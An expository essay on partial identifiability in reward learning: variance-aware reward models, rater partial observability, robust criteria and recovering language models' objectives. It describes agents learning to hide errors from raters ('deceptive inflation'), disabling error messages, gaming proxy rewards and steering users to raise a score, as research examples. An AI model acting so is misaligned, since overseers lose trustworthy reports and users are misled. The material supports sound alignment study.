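Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, study a model that describes each answer's utility by a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation s. The probability that someone prefers the first answer is

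P = Φ((m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. They prove that comparisons alone can't identify both the means and the spreads. Adding a constant to every mean changes nothing, and neither does multiplying all the means and standard deviations by the same positive number. With means of 1 and 0 and standard deviations of 1, for example, 76 per cent of people prefer the first answer. The figure is the same with means of 10 and 0 and standard deviations of 10.

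Two anchor ratings for each answer remove the ambiguity. Suppose raters also say whether an answer is at least acceptable and whether it is good, and let τ₁ and τ₂ be the utilities at which these two labels begin to apply. The share of ratings above each threshold is Φ((m − τ)/s). Applying the inverse of Φ to the two shares gives two numbers, z₁ and z₂, and then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and m = τ₁ + s z₁.

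With τ₁ set to 0 and τ₂ set to 1, an answer judged acceptable in 84 per cent of ratings and good in 50 per cent has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If it is judged acceptable in only 69 per cent and good in still 50 per cent, its mean remains 1 but its standard deviation is 2.

The values 0 and 1 are a convention. The information comes from judging every answer against the same two standards, so the method requires raters to agree on what "good" means. If some raters are stricter than others, the difference will appear in the model as disagreement about the answers.

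Fang and colleagues report better reward models and better-trained language models on four datasets where raters disagreed. However, their anchor labels came from other reward models or from language models acting as judges. A single score from a judge roughly measures how good an answer is, but not how much people disagree about it. The theorem assumes labels that reflect both, so these experiments are weaker evidence that the method recovers human disagreement.

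### When people see only part of what the AI did

*When Your AI Deceives You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) starts with the case where raters can see everything an AI agent did, though they may not always be able to. In this case, comparisons between complete histories determine the total reward of every possible history, up to a constant. That is enough to determine the best policy, even if the rewards of individual states remain ambiguous.

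Suppose an agent is installing software and a rater sees only its log. The agent has installed the drivers and can either stop there, which is worth 0, or try to install the main program. A failed attempt is worth −5 if the log shows the error and −10 if the error is hidden, because nobody will know to fix it. A log with a hidden error looks the same as the log of an agent that stopped. A rater who sees this log and thinks there is a 20 per cent chance of a hidden failure values it at −2, and so prefers it to a visible error. An agent trained with a standard reward model fitted to such ratings will learn to hide its errors. The rater will prefer the visible error only if they think the chance of a hidden failure is above 50 per cent.

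Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. They call a second fault overjustification, where an agent gives up some real value to look better, for example by filling the log with unwanted details to prove that an installation worked. They prove that if what the rater sees depends only on what happened, and standard training on unlimited comparisons produces a suboptimal policy, then that policy must show at least one of these faults relative to the best policy.

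A learner that knows what raters saw and believed can do better. Let G be the list of total rewards for all possible histories, and let B be a matrix that gives the probability a rater assigns to each history after seeing each log. The ratings determine BG up to a constant. A change to G is therefore undetectable if B sends it to zero. Many such changes don't matter, because no assignment of rewards to states could produce them. If Γ is the matrix that turns state rewards into total rewards, the remaining ambiguity is

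ker B ∩ im Γ,

the changes to G that B sends to zero and that some change in the state rewards could produce.

In one of Lang and colleagues' examples, this leaves no ambiguity. The rater can't tell whether an agent quietly installed an optional package or stopped before trying. But comparisons between other logs determine the value of stopping, and the ratings of the ambiguous log then determine the value of the quiet installation.

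In another case, the reward remains ambiguous. A rater sees that an installation worked and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the agent switched off error messages beforehand. Adding 9 to the reward for success with messages off and subtracting 1 from the reward for success with messages on leaves the rater's expected reward unchanged. A learner could therefore infer a reward under which the agent should always switch off error messages.

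When there is no ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred rewards. But Lang and colleagues leave open how to find out what raters believe. Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, analyse a learner that must itself estimate the hidden state. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only one of the three terms in their bound on the reward error. The other two come from the learner's inaccurate model of the world and from the regularisation it needs when some feature directions carry little or no information.

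### Whether the undetermined part matters

Some researchers regard much of this ambiguity as harmless, because if all the rewards that fit the data lead to the same behaviour, it makes no difference which one a system uses. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) take this view in *IR³*, which reconstructs the reward behind a trained language model. They accept that many rewards could have produced the same policy, and say they need one that explains how training changed the model, not the exact reward the developers used.

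Others reply that the undetermined part can control behaviour once conditions change. For example, a softmax agent behaved the same with the earlier ticket that paid £10 one time in ten as with the one that always paid £1. If the first ticket's chance of paying rises to one in two, it is worth £5, while the second is still worth £1. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that if the dynamics change in enough states, data with this ambiguity place essentially no constraint on the learned reward in the new environment.

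The two positions rest on different assumptions about how the reward will be used. An ambiguity in the reward is harmless if it affects neither the observed choices nor the outcome of using the reward. For example, adding a function of the prompt to the reward is harmless if the language model only answers the prompts it receives. Suppose a reward model adds 5 points to every answer to a medical question and none to answers to cooking questions. Training on single answers would be unaffected. But if developers trained an assistant to maximise its total score over a conversation, it could raise that score by steering users from cooking to medical questions. The 5 points would then affect behaviour for the same reason that the shaped reward failed in the locked-door example.

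The optimistic argument also assumes that people have compared answers of every relevant kind. In the email example, weights of 3 and −3 on using the emails fit the comparisons equally well, but lead to different behaviour even on the same prompts. The size of the difference depends on how hard the developers optimise. Suppose the original language model uses the emails in 0.1 per cent of its answers, the reward model happens to give this a weight of 3, and all answers are otherwise equally good. Training with β = 1 would raise the share to 2 per cent, while training with β = 5 would raise it to more than 99.9 per cent. If people's true weight is −3, the assistant would rarely annoy them after training with β = 1, but would do so almost every time after training with β = 5.

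In *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Lazzati and Metelli (2025) define a loss for each use of a learned reward and calculate the largest loss that any reward consistent with the data could cause. They propose this in place of Skalse and Abate's test of whether all the rewards that fit are equivalent for a given use, which they object is hard to check and doesn't show how bad a failure would be. The uninformativeness of the data for a use is the smallest that this worst-case loss can be, across everything the system could do. For example, if the data show only that one plan is better than another by between 1 and 5 units, the safest estimate of the difference is 3, which is wrong by at most 2, so the uninformativeness is 2. The same data could have an uninformativeness of zero for someone who only needs to know which plan is better.

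### Acting when several rewards fit

According to Lazzati and Metelli, most methods pick an arbitrary reward that fits the observed choices and treat it as the true one, without estimating the loss this might cause. To see how the alternatives differ, suppose the assistant can give an ordinary answer worth 0 or one that uses the emails. The second is worth 1 for its known features plus an unknown weight w between −3 and 3.

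The standard Bayesian approach of averaging over a posterior distribution is easy to use, but its result in a null direction comes from the prior. With a prior centred on w = 0, the email answer has an expected value of 1, so the assistant uses the emails. Averaging also doesn't make the assistant cautious. The reward is linear in θ, so the average reward of an answer equals its reward at the average θ, however wide the posterior is. An assistant that is nearly certain w is 0 would choose the same answer as one with a wide posterior centred on 0.

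An assistant that maximises the worst possible reward would give the ordinary answer, because the email answer could be worth −2. It would then miss a gain of 4 if users like the feature. Lazzati and Metelli's criterion can lead to the opposite choice. It compares each option with the best one available under the same reward, so the email answer could lose at most 2 and the ordinary answer could lose 4. Under this criterion, an assistant that has to pick one of them should use the emails. "Robust" can mean different things, so developers have to decide whether a missed benefit counts as a loss.

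Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, apply the worst-reward approach when developers have an imperfect substitute, or proxy, for the true reward. They assume that the two have a correlation of k over the behaviour of some reference policy, and look for the policy that does best under the worst reward with that correlation. If P is how far a new policy raises the proxy, and D is the chi-squared divergence, which measures how much its behaviour differs from the reference policy's, then the improvement in the true reward is at least

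kP − √(1 − k²) √(D − P²),

with both rewards measured in standard deviations under the reference policy.

Suppose k is 0.8. A policy that raises the proxy by 1 with D = 2 is sure to improve the true reward by at least 0.2. A policy that raises the proxy by 2 with D = 13 might lower the true reward by 0.2. In tests on five environments, Liu and colleagues' method achieved better worst-case rewards than an earlier method with a simpler penalty for departing from the reference policy.

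The guarantee covers only policies that stay within what the reference policy sometimes does. For other policies, the correlation places no limit on the reward, so the worst case is arbitrarily bad. If the reference policy never used a person's emails, the new one never would either, even if doing so would be very useful. The developers must also choose k, and they can't use the comparisons to measure how well a proxy matches a reward that nobody can observe. Liu and colleagues make the method less cautious by assuming that the true reward is linear in known features, which is safe only if the list of features is complete.

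Another option is to return every reward that fits the observed choices. *Pooled Inverse Optimization* (Ahmadi, Ganjkhanloo and Ghobadi, 2026) studies someone who faces the same problem every day, with fixed limits and a linear objective. The best decision is almost always a single corner of the set of possible decisions. The objectives that make this corner best form a cone with as many dimensions as the objective has weights, and observing the same decision again can't shrink it. Their method estimates the decision and reports the whole cone.

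This is the most honest response, but someone else then has to decide what to do. In the email example, the assistant would report that it can't rank the two answers. If an assistant did that often, people would have to make most of its decisions for it.

The remaining option is to ask raters directly. If people's true weight is −3, developers could estimate w with a standard error of 0.5 by showing raters the ordinary answer and the email answer about 38 times. This takes the raters' time, and the developers must first realise that the feature exists and matters. Asking is also risky if people can judge the feature only by experiencing it.

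Sometimes the raters need more ways to reply. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people say that they can't compare two options, for example because one car journey is faster and the other is safer. Such replies can reveal a conflict between objectives that a forced choice would hide. But modelling them requires a reward with several dimensions, which is ambiguous in more ways than a constant shift. In their model, for instance, swapping the values of the two objectives for every journey leaves the probability of every reply unchanged. There is also usually no single best policy, so someone still has to decide how much safety to give up for speed.

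### Inferring a language model's own objective

Researchers have also used a trained language model's answers to try to infer what it is optimising. They can test their methods by training a model on a known reward and trying to recover that reward.

Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, trained two small models to avoid toxic language, then fitted reward models that scored the trained models' answers above those of the untrained versions. The best recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 and 89 per cent accuracy. For the smaller model, each of the 60 rounds of fitting produced a different reward model. Eight of these performed similarly well, but some gave large penalties for toxic text while others gave large bonuses for harmless text.

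A single toxicity classifier supplied the reward in Joselowitz and colleagues' experiment, so this variety shows what the data left undetermined rather than how people differ. They nevertheless see it as a strength, because it offers a range of rewards that might reflect different human preferences.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, measure non-uniqueness by estimating a posterior distribution over linear rewards, which they update in five rounds with new pairs of answers. To test the result, they retrain the original model with the average reward from each round. With the first round's reward, the model learned to avoid toxic words by writing repetitive or broken-off text. The rewards from later rounds reduced toxicity about as much as the true reward did. The first-round result is direct evidence that a poorly determined reward can fail under optimisation even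 when the task stays the same.

Bou and colleagues' measure of progress, the volume of the posterior, is less reliable. Their approximation treats the errors in different weights as independent, so it can't represent a trade-off between two weights. For the nearly degenerate traveller after 1,000 sets of choices, it would give a standard error of 0.04 for the weight on time, when the correct figure is 0.85. A shrinking volume therefore doesn't show that the uncertainty along the flat directions is shrinking.

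*Learning from Failures* (Patel, Bou and colleagues, 2025) focuses on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. It proves that requiring a minimum gap in these pairs reduces the set of rewards that fit, and it reports better recovery than with standard methods. The proof is weaker than it sounds, because the researcher chooses the gap, which can't be inferred from the model's behaviour. The scale of the reward is also free, so any reward that already ranks those pairs correctly can satisfy the requirement if we multiply all its weights by a large enough number.

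Beigi and colleagues compare a model's answers before and after training. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = (1/β) [log π(y | x) − log π₀(y | x) + log Z(x)],

so the answers determine the reward except for a term that depends only on the prompt. The recovered rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New models trained on them were almost indistinguishable from the originals, winning between 48 and 52 per cent of direct comparisons.

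Apart from the prompt term, this reward measures how training changed the model's probabilities. Like the log-policy reward that van der Laan and colleagues use, it may predict wrongly under new dynamics. It also assigns no preference where training did not change the probabilities. For example, if a model flattered its users equally before and after training, the recovered reward would not reflect that flattery.

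*Discovering Implicit Large Language Model Alignment Objectives* (2026) expresses the recovered objective as a list of readable criteria. In tests with known objectives, these criteria accounted for more than 90 per cent of the effect of training. In a study of safety training, they revealed a growing willingness to discuss illegal acts. An auditor can check such a list more easily than a vector of weights, but even when a list fits closely, another could fit equally well.

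An auditor who wants to know what a model will do in new conditions may do better not to settle on one objective. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) considers every world model consistent with an agent's past behaviour and examines which actions those world models would allow after the agent's environment changes. If they allow both a safe action and a harmful one, the past behaviour is not enough to call the agent safe.

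### What people choose and what is good for them

Even a perfectly identified reward describes only what drives a person's choices. The rater who preferred the log without an error message wanted working software, and chose the log that hid a failure because of a false belief. A learner that models the belief correctly can sometimes recover what the rater wanted. But more data about choices can't establish whether getting it would be good for the rater. That also requires an assumption about how what the rater wants relates to what is good for them.

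Ahmadi and colleagues' main application shows where such an assumption can enter. They used American survey data on the diets of women with high blood pressure and either diabetes or prediabetes. For each woman, their method finds the diet that meets limits on salt and other nutrients while staying as close as possible to what she reported eating. The limits come from DASH, an eating plan designed to lower blood pressure, not from the women's choices. Even if a woman's meals show exactly how much she likes salty food, we can't infer from them that she should eat less of it, or that she would be wrong to accept the risk.
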